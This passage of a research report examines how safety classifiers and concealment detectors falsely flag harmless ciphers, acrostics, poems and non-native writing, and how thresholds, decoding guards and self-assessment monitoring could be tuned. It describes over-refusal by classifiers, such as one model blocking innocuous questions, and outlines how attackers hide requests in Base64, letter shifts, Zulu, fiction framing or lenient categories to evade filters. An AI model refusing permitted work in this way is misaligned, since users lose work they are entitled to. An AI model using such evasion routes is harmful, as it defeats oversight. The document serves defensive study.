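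Two months later, Anthropic relaxed the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic expected far fewer switches on everyday health questions and educational biology. If the same reduction applied to the 120 questions, Fable 5 would now block six or seven instead of 43. It might well block fewer, since the update was meant to help with questions like these.

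### Evidence on writers, puzzle makers and security students

There seem to be no published surveys or interview studies of how often concealment detectors stop the work of fiction writers, poets, puzzle makers, language learners or security students. The experiments in earlier sections tested texts and requests, so they can't show how often real users meet a false alarm or what they do next.

Most anecdotes about false alarms concern Fable 5. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* collected cases from June 2026 in which the model refused innocuous prompts. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to the publication that the safeguards had been too strict. Such stories show that false alarms happened, but not how often, because people are more likely to complain about a block than to report an ordinary conversation. They also rarely reveal the cause. For example, a writer whose cipher story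 is blocked can't tell whether the classifier reacted to the cipher, to a poisoning in the plot or to both.

Counting blocked requests could also understate the cost, because some writers stop trying. If a puzzle maker gives up on ciphers after two refusals, the provider will record fewer false alarms even though the detector is no more accurate.

The measured evidence for security students covers only theory. Fable 5 answered all 15 questions on computer security in the June test. Practical work is probably different, since Anthropic tells users to expect high rates of switching even on routine cybersecurity tasks. A student could get a full explanation of how an attack works, then lose access to Fable when asking for help with the laboratory exercise on it. Anthropic runs a verification programme that eases its cybersecurity restrictions on Opus for people with a legitimate defensive purpose,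 but an exercise in attacking a practice machine may not easily fit that description.

### Detectors of AI authorship

The best evidence on how detectors treat particular groups of writers comes from AI-authorship detectors, a related technology. These detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text, and some teachers use them to check students' essays. Attributing a human's essay to AI is their closest equivalent to a false alarm on a harmless acrostic.

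An authorship detector looks for the source of a text rather than for anything hidden inside it. A false alarm from one can lead to an accusation of cheating, which is more serious for a student than having to rephrase a question to a chatbot.

Many concealment filters and authorship detectors use perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, but in opposite ways. A concealment filter flags text that is too unpredictable, such as ciphertext. An authorship detector usually flags text that is too predictable, because language models tend to choose probable words. Students who write in simple English are therefore at more risk from authorship detectors, while writers of lipograms are at more risk from concealment filters. The error rates of one kind of detector can't be used to estimate those of the other, but both raise false alarms when they rely on a feature that harmless writing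 also has.

The best-known result is from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. As Schnell (2026) recounts in *Who Wrote This?*, Weixin Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

Liang and colleagues traced much of the problem to low perplexity, which means that the text is easy to predict. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and familiar constructions, which lower perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%.

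A later study by Jiang and colleagues, which Schnell also describes, found no disadvantage for non-native writers. The researchers built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to postgraduate study, and these detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly. This result is compatible with that of Liang and colleagues, who tested general detectors on texts from other sources, because Jiang and colleagues developed and tested their detectors on one standard kind of essay.

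### The limit that overlap sets

Schnell uses a standard result from statistics to show why some errors are unavoidable. Let P(x) be the probability that a human writer produces the text x, and Q(x) the probability that an AI produces it. If human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest average error rate that any detector can achieve is

lowest error = ½ × sum over all texts x of min(P(x), Q(x))

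The sum measures how far the two kinds of writing overlap. It ranges from 0, when they have nothing in common and a perfect detector is possible, to 1, when they are identical and the best detector is no better than a coin toss. With an overlap of 0.1, even the best detector gets 5% of texts wrong.

No single P describes all human writing. A child in an exam, a lawyer and a poet produce different kinds of text, and some kinds overlap with AI writing far more than others. A detector that works well on average can therefore fail badly on one group.

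Teachers can also misread a detector's score. A result of "98% AI-generated" looks like the probability that a student cheated, but Schnell notes that it may measure something else, such as the share of sentences that look AI-written. Even a true probability would depend on how many students use AI, because of the base-rate problem described earlier.

### Essays and manuscripts by non-native writers

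More recent studies confirm that a writer's background affects these detectors, but the size of the effect varies widely. In *Who Writes What*, Li and Wan (2025) used 5,138 essays by 2,569 people, nearly all of them learners of English in Asia, and essays on the same subjects by 12 language models. With each detector set to flag 5% of human texts, a writer's level of English and language environment affected nearly every detector's accuracy. Accuracy here includes AI essays that the detector missed, so the result doesn't by itself show that weaker writers were accused more often.

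Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used a far larger collection of 135,389 documents by non-native writers, in versions from before and after professional editing. The documents came from Wordvice, an English editing company where one of the three works. More than a third of the orders were for admissions documents, so the collection covers students as well as researchers. About 105,000 documents dated from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as the period before ChatGPT, so practically any alarm on these was false.

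The table gives the share of these older documents that eight of the 13 detectors flagged:

| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A student's chance of a false accusation could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to almost certain, depending on which detector the university chose. Editing raised that chance with some detectors and lowered it with others, although the author and the content stayed the same. For MAGE, another part of the paper gives a larger fall over the same period, 13 percentage points instead of nine.

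The most extreme false alarm rates partly reflect the choice of threshold. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for each detector. In their test, the detector GLTR flagged 99.9% of human texts. Li and Wan reproduce figures from an earlier benchmark, RAID, in which GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 but only 0.05% at 0.95.

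The effect of editing is better evidence than the absolute rates, because the same threshold applied to both versions of a document. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in how scores changed. The study also included no essays by native speakers, so it can't show whether non-native writers fared worse than native speakers would have.

### Human poems taken for AI

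In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) collected 1,513 poems by 11 human authors and had three language models write poems in the same authors' styles. They then asked a fourth model, Gemma 4, to identify the poems written by humans, without giving it any training examples.

Gemma labelled about 20% of the human poems (roughly 300) as AI-written. It also had to name the feature that most influenced each decision. For 30.1% of these mislabelled poems, that feature was a rigid and predictable rhyme scheme, and for another 26.8% it was generic or clichéd metaphors. Biswas and colleagues print one human poem in this style, which rhymes "apart" with "heart" and "light" with "right".

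Regular rhyme is a mild form of constrained writing, so this is some evidence that following a formal rule can make a human poem look suspicious. There was a real basis for treating rhyme as a cue, since Gemma also named rigid rhyme in 36.7% of the AI poems it identified correctly. It recognised human poems mainly by their unconventional grammar, spelling and text-message abbreviations. A poet who corrected the spelling and tightened the rhymes might therefore have been more likely to get a false alarm.

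These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. A model's stated reason may not be what determined its answer. The study doesn't report how many human poems had strict rhymes in total, so we can't calculate a false-positive rate for rhymed verse. With only 11 authors, a few people's habits could account for many of the errors.

Four conventional detectors did worse, wrongly flagging between 23% and 34% of the human poems. Binoculars flagged 23%, although it had flagged almost none of the manuscripts in Park and colleagues' study. A detector based on log-likelihood flagged 26% of the poems, down from 99.8% of the manuscripts. Different thresholds may explain much of these changes. Still, a teacher of creative writing couldn't have predicted either detector's rate for poems from its results on academic prose.

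Human judges also raised false alarms in this experiment. Biswas and colleagues asked 16 people who knew English poetry to judge a sample of the poems. In 46 of 80 judgements of human poems (57.5%), the judges attributed the poem to AI. They saw three AI poems for every human one, and the researchers note that they should also have recruited native English speakers.

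## Does decoding a text before judging it remove false alarms?

If a filter can decode a cipher, it can judge the message instead of the encoding. Apparent encoding then becomes a reason to read a text more carefully, and the filter should let through a Base64 party invitation but not Base64 instructions for a bomb.

Decoding should prevent some of the false alarms described so far. However, the published systems handle only a few formats, and their developers have hardly tested them on harmless text that needs decoding. Decoding can also cause new false alarms.

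### How DecipherGuard works

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, built a system of this kind for customer service chatbots, working with Transurban, an Australian toll-road company. It adds a decoding stage to LlamaGuard, the general filter for harmful content described earlier. Each message goes through four steps:

1. Try to decode the message as Base64. If this works, go to step 4 with the result.
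2. Identify the language. If it is Zulu, translate the message into English and go to step 4.
3. Shift the letters through every position in the alphabet and keep the version that looks most like English.
4. Give the text to LlamaGuard, which labels it safe or unsafe.

The system lists Zulu as a disguise, like Base64, because attackers have used less common languages to get past filters trained on English. But Zulu is also the first language of more than ten million people.

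Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned LlamaGuard on about 1,900 attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that the original filter and the complete system caught:

| Attack | LlamaGuard | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Letter-shift cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |
| All ten kinds tested | 57.65% | 94.05% |

DecipherGuard wrongly flagged 1.12% of 2,000 harmless prompts, or about 22, compared with 0.13% for LlamaGuard. But all these prompts were in plain English, so we can learn almost nothing from them about false alarms on harmless ciphers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless messages in code or in other languages could trigger the decoding stage, and leave measuring this to future work. Such gaps are common. For example, Handa and colleagues put harmless texts through ten ciphers to test decoding but did not report how often models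 refused them, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their study of look-alike letters.

Another result suggests that DecipherGuard may still react to a text's form. With fine-tuning but no decoding stage, LlamaGuard caught 92.31% of all attacks. The test had equal numbers of ten kinds of attack, so even if LlamaGuard caught every attack of the other seven kinds, it must have caught at least 74% of the Base64, cipher and Zulu attacks combined. Before fine-tuning, it had caught almost none of the Base64 attacks. It probably learned that such text is usually an attack, since it is unlikely to have learned to read Base64 from so few examples. The training examples were all attacks, so training did not discourage this shortcut. If the decoding stage fails on a harmless cipher, the classifier may flag it anyway.

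### A clue in a children's mystery

Suppose a teacher is writing a mystery story for nine-year-olds. The heroine finds a note that reads "PHHW PH DW WKH ROG PLOO", moves each letter back three places and gets "meet me at the old mill". The teacher wants a chatbot's opinion and could send the note alone or the whole 600-word chapter.

| Filter | Note alone | Whole chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Average characters per token | Flags it | Passes it |
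| Characters per token in a five-token window | Flags it | Flags it |
| DecipherGuard | Decodes it, then judges the invitation | Decodes nothing, then judges the chapter with the note still in cipher |

The first two filters, described earlier, check only the note's form, so either would return the same result if the note gave the time of a robbery.

DecipherGuard should handle the note well on its own. The note isn't Base64 or Zulu, and only one of the 26 shifts produces an English sentence. That sentence is about a meeting at a mill, which gives LlamaGuard no reason to flag it.

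The whole chapter is already in English, so DecipherGuard does not need to shift its letters. LlamaGuard would probably pass it, which is the right result, but the note would go unchecked, and an attacker could exploit the same gap.

A more careful design would look for the odd passage, decode it and judge it together with the surrounding story. The sliding window could find the passage, since a false alarm at that stage would only waste some computing time.

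### Deciding when to decode

Shavit (2026), in *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection*, sets stricter conditions for decoding. In this detector, one language model runs a program that cleans up the input and divides it into segments, and other model calls check each segment. The program decodes Base64 only if the text passes three tests:

- It has at least a minimum length.
- A large enough share of its characters belong to the Base64 alphabet, which consists of letters, digits, the plus sign and the slash.
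- The decoding succeeds.

The length test matters because short words can be valid Base64 by accident. For example, "ally" decodes to "jYr". About one in 20 random strings of four lowercase letters decodes entirely to characters in ASCII, the basic computer character set, compared with about one in 3.5 million strings of 20 letters. The alphabet test does little to exclude English words, because the Base64 alphabet includes every English letter.

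The detector labels decoded text malicious if it contains words typical of jailbreaks or is hard to read, even when the models did not flag it. This rule could flag a puzzle with two layers of encoding. If the teacher encoded the enciphered note in Base64, decoding the Base64 would produce "PHHW PH DW WKH ROG PLOO", which is still unreadable. Another rule clears text that appears to report on an attack, unless it shows signs of weapons instructions, but no similar rule covers puzzles or fiction.

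Shavit tested the detector with three language models on 200 harmless prompts. It flagged none with DeepSeek-V3.2, one (0.5%) with GPT-4o and four (2%) with GPT-5.2. A language model wrote the harmless prompts, and Shavit warns that these false-positive rates are only approximate for real traffic. The main test used attacks in the style of AutoDAN, a program that generates fluent jailbreak prompts, so it provides little evidence about the Base64 stage.

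False alarm rates may be higher than these for long texts, because a detector normally flags the whole input if even one segment looks suspicious. If each segment had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag 7% of harmless stories with 15 segments and 87% of harmless novels with 400.

### Where decoding goes wrong

A short text may have more than one sensible reading. If you move each letter of "hush" back six places in the alphabet, you get "bomb". Both are ordinary English words, so a decoder that picks the most English-like version could easily pick the wrong one. Whole sentences rarely have a second sensible reading.

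Invented ciphers cause the opposite problem, because the decoder finds no reading. The operator then has to either block the text, which means judging it by form alone again, or pass it, which gives attackers an obvious way to evade the detector.

An alternative is to train the guard on disguised text, but small differences between ciphers can matter. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) includes a test with Russian typed on a keyboard set to English, where "привет" ("hello") comes out as "ghbdtn". People often do this by accident. The training cipher turned several letters into punctuation that the test cipher handled differently, and the guard missed 67.5% of harmful requests in the test. After the developers matched the two ciphers and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%.

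That guard also flagged 500 of 3,599 harmless requests with altered text (13.9%), but 69 of 4,234 unaltered ones (1.6%). Training changes that reduced missed attacks on disguised text often increased false alarms, and vice versa.

Poor translation can make a harmless message look violent. The usual Zulu expression for making a phone call, *ukushaya ucingo*, literally means "to hit the wire". Good translation software translates this correctly, but a weaker system might give the classifier a sentence about somebody going to hit something. Errors in translation or language identification may also partly explain the lower detection rate for Zulu in DecipherGuard's results.

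Decoding a text successfully helps only if the guard judges the plain version well. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model restate each request in plain language before a guard judged it. They took their harmless requests from the difficult part of OR-Bench and sent each one as text or as an image.

With a guard called WildGuard, the restatement reduced refusals of harmless text from 79% to 68% but raised refusals of harmless images from 17% to 57%. WildGuard can't read images, so the original 17% were all refusals by the model itself. Once the images were restated as text, WildGuard blocked many of them. Decoding increased refusals of harmless requests in nine of the ten combinations of five guards and two models. Refusal rates on everyday messages should be much lower than on these difficult prompts.

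The restatements also lost much of the original wording. For attacks in images, a direct transcript kept about 80% of the original request's content words, while the decoded restatement kept about 40%. A poem would probably lose more of its wording, since the model had to restate each request in one or two sentences.

A filter has to judge an acrostic twice, because either the poem or the message spelled by its initials could contain a threat. Decoding the birthday poem for Anna produces only her name, so a filter that read only the decoded text would miss a threat in the rest of the poem. But a filter that checks both and blocks the text when either looks harmful has two chances to raise a false alarm.

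*Blind, Not Weak* tried a similar double check on its harmless requests, though not on acrostics. When guards judged both the decoded request and the text before decoding, all but the most lenient refused 83% to 91% of the harmless requests.

### Separating a request from its framing

Decoding can also create false alarms. Suppose the next note in the teacher's story is a ransom demand that decodes to "bring the gold or the boy dies". A classifier that looks for harmful content would find nothing in the ciphertext but might well flag the decoded note. Only the story shows that no one is in danger. But attackers also put harmful requests in stories, so a filter can't excuse a text just because it is fiction.

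Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, try to separate a request's goal from its framing, the way the user presents it. They built a set of 6,269 prompts in which the same framing appears with different goals and the same goal with different framings. In both prompts of one pair, the user is a consultant on a film script. The script has to explain how a character cheats in online exams in one prompt, and how a character protects creative work from piracy in the other.

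They then trained a small network to turn a language model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training brings the goal numbers closer together when two prompts share a goal but not a framing, and the framing numbers closer together when they share a framing but not a goal. It also limits the overlap between the lists and checks that together they can reproduce the original activations.

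Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing numbers. It learns the normal pattern from about 1,200 harmless prompts and gives a new prompt x the score

s(x) = ‖z − PPᵀz‖²

Here z is the prompt's list of framing numbers on a standard scale, and PPᵀz is the part of z that follows the main ways harmless prompts vary. The score measures the remainder. FrameShield flags prompts that score above the estimated 95th percentile for harmless framings, so if the estimate is right, it should flag about 5% of harmless prompts like those it learned from.

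This design is a problem for novelists because it flags unusual framings instead of harmful goals. If it separated framing from goal perfectly, both film-script prompts would get the same score. In practice, the framing numbers also carry information about the goal. With Llama 3, the goal explained 18% of their variation and the framing 22%. Farzam and colleagues keep some overlap because they think it helps detection.

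They report accuracy and F1 but no false-positive rate. If about half of the test prompts were harmless, which fits the results across models, the version that reads the model's last layer has an estimated false-positive rate of a few percent with Llama 3 and Mistral but roughly 80% with Llama 2. Choosing the layer that best separated harmful from harmless prompts reduced the estimated rate for Llama 2 to about 15%. None of these estimates covers fiction separately.

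Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt labeled harmless asks for a thriller chapter that includes step-by-step methods cults use to recruit people. An alarm on it counts as false, but some readers would consider it justified.

A detector that used the goal numbers would be closer to what the teacher needs, because it could compare the requests in the two film scripts. Farzam and colleagues did not test such a detector.

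### Asking the model afterwards

A capable language model can often decode a text, translate it and take the story into account without a separate tool for each job. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, a study published on the forum LessWrong, found that asking general models whether a question was harmful worked much better than using specialised commercial filters. Some of those filters caught almost nothing when the text was encoded in Base64.

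Anthropic's self-assessment uses the same model that handled the conversation. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction that the user doesn't see. Claude then records a priority score for reviewers, whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

Self-assessment agrees with the stronger classifier more often on serious cases. Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic report that, at a 1% false-positive rate on Fable 5, self-assessment flags 94% of the high-priority conversations, compared with 78% of all the conversations the classifier flags.

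The main advantage for ciphers is that Claude may already have solved them. If the teacher asks whether the old-mill note is too difficult, Claude will probably decode it to answer. The assessment can then use the decoded message, the chapter and the teacher's question, while an input filter might have only the ciphertext. The assessment can also cover any cipher Claude can read, without a prepared list of formats.

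A better model should therefore make a better judge. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's results, the share of harmful conversations caught rose from about 16% with the smallest of four models to 96% with the largest, both at a 1% false-positive rate. The assessment added less than 2% to the computation because the model had already processed the conversation.

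*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) objects that a prompt which persuades Claude to help an attacker may also influence its assessment. A separate filter is less capable but doesn't share the model's mistake. False alarms could arise in the same way. If Claude mistook a puzzle for an attack when it answered, it might repeat the mistake in its assessment.

There is some evidence that asking a model to judge a request separately can correct its initial response, at least for harmful requests. In the LessWrong study, Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the questions that it identified as harmful when asked, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

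The 1% rate is an overall figure based on the stronger classifier's labels, so it doesn't show how well self-assessment performs on constrained writing. Anthropic has published no separate rate for ciphers, acrostics or poems, and no comparison with human judgements of them.

A false alarm here at least doesn't interrupt the user. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment used as an immediate block reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what triggered it and try again. Anthropic instead groups the results every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in a day to its safety team. A novelist who spent a day writing coded ransom notes could be referred to that team without knowing it, though a reviewer who read the conversation would probably recognise it as fiction.

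## How should thresholds and tests be set so that harmless constrained writing passes?

The right threshold for a detector depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss. Whether the threshold suits poems and puzzles depends on which harmless texts the operator used to set and test it.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Suppose a text has a probability p of being harmful. Blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of letting it through is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

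p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is a simple case of a rule that Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives for any choice between two classes. The simple case assumes that correct decisions carry no penalty. Only the ratio of the penalties for the two kinds of error matters, so they don't have to be measured in money.

Students who hide swear words in acrostics do mild harm. If their school thinks that blocking an innocent poem is three times as bad as missing a swear word, it should block a poem only if p, the probability that the poem contains a hidden swear word, is above 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%.

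Suppose that missing a disguised request for help with a nerve agent is 100,000 times as bad as blocking an innocent message. The threshold for blocking then falls to a probability of 1 in 100,001, or about 0.001%. The policy would still be right even if nearly all the messages it blocked were harmless. Elkan similarly argues that a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

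The detector in the first section's example would easily justify blocking by this standard, even though only 0.94% of its alarms were correct. It stopped 95 harmful messages and raised 9,999 false alarms. If each miss does as much harm as 100,000 false alarms, the detector prevents about 950 times as much harm as it causes. This is a strong argument for strict thresholds, and it holds even when most alarms are false.

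But the same argument can justify blocking every message. That detector left about 990,000 messages unflagged, and five of them were harmful. If a miss were a million times as bad as a false alarm, the operator would have to block any message with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. The unflagged messages have about a five-in-a-million chance, so they would be blocked too.

Thresholds should be based on a more careful estimate of the expected harm from a missed detection. That harm is the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by how much one answer raises its probability. The increase is tiny if the answer is already in a library and larger if the model can provide information the library lacks. The harm also depends on what a text could contain. Four initials that spell "Anna" can't contain instructions for a nerve agent, so the threshold for nerve agents shouldn't apply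 to them.

### Scores that look like probabilities

The cost rule requires a real probability, which a detector's score usually isn't. PromptGuard, for example, scores inputs from 0 to 1. Jacob and colleagues found that it flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs at the default threshold of 0.5, and they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to reduce this to about 1%. According to *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the best guards at sorting harmful text from harmless, but their confidence scores are less reliable than those of some weaker classifiers.

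One cause is the mix of examples in training. Jacob and colleagues trained their own detector on roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, whereas real traffic is almost all harmless. Elkan shows how to correct for this, provided that only the proportions have changed. For a classifier trained on equal numbers, the correction is

real odds of harm = odds implied by the score × (harmful texts / harmless texts in real traffic)

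A score of 99% implies odds of 99 to 1. If 100 messages in a million are harmful, the real odds are about 99 × 0.0001 = 0.0099, a probability of roughly 1%.

The same correction applies to a single type of message, such as acrostics or Base64. If harm is rarer among acrostics than in other messages, the same score is weaker evidence of harm, and the operator should require a higher score before flagging an acrostic. The threshold for Base64 should be lower if attacks make up an unusually large share of Base64 messages, although this would also flag more harmless ones. There seem to be no published figures for how common harm is in either type.

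### When blocking isn't the only response

A gentler response costs a harmless user less, but may prevent less harm. Suppose it costs c when the text is harmless and prevents a share e of the damage when the text is harmful. It is better than doing nothing when

p > c / (c + e × C_FN)

For example, let a false block cost 1 and a miss cost 99. If the operator can only block or pass, the threshold is 1%. Now add a second check that catches 90% of harmful texts and costs harmless users 0.01 on average, counting both the delay and its own occasional mistakes. The cheapest responses become:

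| Probability of harm | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.011% | Let the text through |
| 0.011% to 9.1% | Run the second check |
| Above 9.1% | Block the text |

The operator should now examine far more texts and block fewer outright. Before, the operator would have blocked a cipher puzzle with a 2% chance of being harmful, but now only delays it briefly.

Anthropic's current classifiers work in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, while the whole system refused 0.05%, so about 99% of the exchanges that triggered the probe went ahead. One large classifier run on every exchange refused slightly less, 0.038%, but added 150% to the computation, compared with 3.5% for the two-stage system. Testers also found serious weaknesses in the two-stage system at a little over half the rate they did in the single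 classifier.

The harm done by acting on a flag can depend on the kind of writing. If software rewords a flagged answer, someone who wanted advice on time management loses little, but for someone who wanted an acrostic, the rewording is probably as bad as a block.

### What an average hides

Suppose that 5,000 of a million harmless messages are constrained writing and that a detector flags 30% of them. Those 1,500 false alarms add only 0.15 percentage points to the overall false positive rate. If the detector flags 0.1% of everything else, the overall rate is about 0.25%, which many operators would accept. Yet constrained writing would make up 0.5% of the harmless messages and about 60% of the false alarms.

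*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a method is always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%. The method still meets a target of 90% average accuracy.

Real detectors can come close to this. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen injection detectors on ordinary text and on harmless output from software tools, such as database records. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs in one collection and 66.9% in another. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. PIGuard, which gives the same scores as the InjecGuard detector described earlier, gave its maximum score to a message that read only "Password updated."

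Of the fifteen detectors, those with high false alarm rates on one collection of tool outputs tended to have high rates on the other. Rates on ordinary text didn't predict the rates on either collection. By analogy, a detector's low false alarm rate on emails is weak evidence that its rate on sonnets will be low.

False alarm rates can also vary with length. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on long harmless documents, and it flagged 41% in a task about résumés, 73% in one about code, 75% in one about academic papers and 95% in one about emails. In Liu's tests, the same family of detectors flagged at most 0.6% of tool outputs. The build-up of false alarms over many segments, described earlier, may explain part of the difference, although the documents differed in more than length. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a 1% false alarm rate per window becomes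 98% for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. To keep the rate for such documents at 0.1%, the detector could flag only about one harmless window in 400,000. Both calculations treat the windows as independent, so setting the threshold from the highest score in each of many whole documents is safer.

### Setting a threshold from harmless texts

An operator can control false alarms without knowing any probabilities of harm. The method, called conformal prediction, needs only a sample of harmless texts:

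1. Collect n harmless texts that the detector didn't train on.
2. Score each text and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, α.
4. Use the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold and flag any text that scores higher. The half-brackets mean rounding up.

With 999 texts and an α of 1%, the position is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. A new harmless text is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places before, between and after the sample's scores. Only ten of those places lie above the 990th score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%. Tied scores can only lower that chance.

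This works even with a poor detector, which will keep to the chosen FPR but miss most harmful texts. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, show the effect on email, where the task was to catch phishing and spam. They aimed for an FPR of 1% and compared ordinary thresholds with conformal ones based on 2,000 legitimate emails:

| Scoring model | FPR, ordinary threshold | TPR, ordinary threshold | FPR, conformal threshold | TPR, conformal threshold |
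|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Asked for the probability that each email was phishing, Claude and GPT-4o gave only 11 and 10 different values, respectively. Many emails therefore had the same score, and the threshold could move only in large jumps. For GPT-4o, the first threshold that met the target lost more than a third of the detections. Averaging three answers per email gave finer scores and a true positive rate of 73.2% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. An operator who asks a chatbot to rate the danger of poems is likely to have the same problem.

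Bista and colleagues also use the ranking to decide how to respond to each email. They set limits so that at most 10% of legitimate emails should go to a human analyst or get a stricter response, at most 1% should go to a specialist or get a stricter response, and at most 0.5% should be blocked automatically. Staff can reverse these blocks.

The promised FPR is an average over all the samples an operator might have drawn, so the true FPR with any one sample may be higher. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this rate across samples. With 999 texts and an α of 0.1%, the true FPR has about a 37% chance of exceeding 0.1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%. With 9,999 texts, it has only a 5% chance of exceeding about 0.16%.

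Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 examples for a target false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, and a stricter target needs more. Researchers often use far fewer. *PVDetector* (2026) uses 100 harmless queries to set thresholds for an FPR of at most 1%. That limit allows a threshold low enough to flag one of the 100, in which case the expected FPR on new queries is about 2%.

The method also assumes that future harmless texts resemble the sample. When Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold with legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, the FPR was 2.1% instead of 1%. Changing the detector has a similar effect. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times, changing only the random seed, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Operators therefore have to set the threshold again after every update.

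### A threshold for each slice

Calibrating a detector's threshold on all traffic at once doesn't protect poems from false alarms. If poems make up 0.5% of the sample, the detector could flag every one of them and still meet a 1% false-alarm target.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a remedy, which is to follow the same steps separately for each group. Acrostics then get a threshold based on harmless acrostics, and Persian messages get one based on harmless Persian messages. This requires software that assigns each text to a group. If the same software also sorts the calibration texts, the promised rate holds for the texts it labels as acrostics, but not for acrostics it mistakes for prose.

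Each slice also needs its own sample of harmless texts. For an α of 0.1%, the formula gives no usable threshold with fewer than 999 texts. An operator with only 200 harmless lipograms can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 0.5%.

In the closest experiment to this, Revankar and colleagues recalibrated their encoding probe. They attribute high false alarm rates mainly to the lack of harmless encoding tasks in calibration samples. Recalibrating with 200 harmless explanations of encoding reduced the false positive rate on Mistral-7B from 18.8% to under 5%, but they don't report how many attacks the probe still caught on that model. In a more general test, recalibrating on 100 harmless examples kept 85% to 95% of the original true positive rate.

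Text that explains a cipher is easier to tell apart from an attack than harmless text written in a cipher. Revankar and colleagues recalibrated the probe for a mix of acrostic poetry and similar harmless tasks with 20 examples, choosing a threshold that still caught at least 80% of malicious encoding. The probe still flagged about 20% of the harmless texts. That figure is rough because their published test of such tasks has only ten harmless texts. If it held for the 5,000 messages in the example above, the probe would still raise 1,000 false alarms.

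A new threshold can't separate malicious texts from harmless ones much better, because their scores overlap too much. A malicious text scored higher than a harmless one only 84% of the time. Improving on this would take a better detector or evidence from outside the text.

### If attackers imitate the lenient slice

Attackers already write poems, and a separate, more lenient threshold for poems could make them harder to catch. They could use a published list of the categories with lenient thresholds to choose a form. An attacker needs only one category where they can evade detection, so the operator has to defend all of them.

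However, attackers who move into a small slice can quickly raise its share of harmful messages. Suppose that one of 5,000 constrained messages is harmful, and attackers then add 100 more harmful ones. The harmful share rises from 0.02% to about 2%, and by the cost rule the threshold should come down again. An operator could notice the change by checking a random sample from each slice every week, but the lower threshold would then flag more harmless poems.

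The operator can raise the threshold for blocking poems but keep a low one for the second check, so that flagged poems are still examined. If that check decodes the text and judges the content, an attacker gains much less by imitating a poem's form. The operator should also measure the TPR within each slice, because a threshold that lets through nearly every harmful acrostic is too lenient, even if it causes few false alarms.

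Revankar and colleagues tried 24 ways of making an attack look legitimate, such as presenting it as a cryptography demonstration or a routine part of an email, in 120 trials on Qwen-7B. At a threshold recalibrated for harmless encoding tasks, the probe missed only three attacks that produced the encoded password, and in all three the "encoding" left the password unchanged. This is encouraging, but the probe catches such disguises because it also reacts to harmless encoding, so it raises false alarms on real acrostics.

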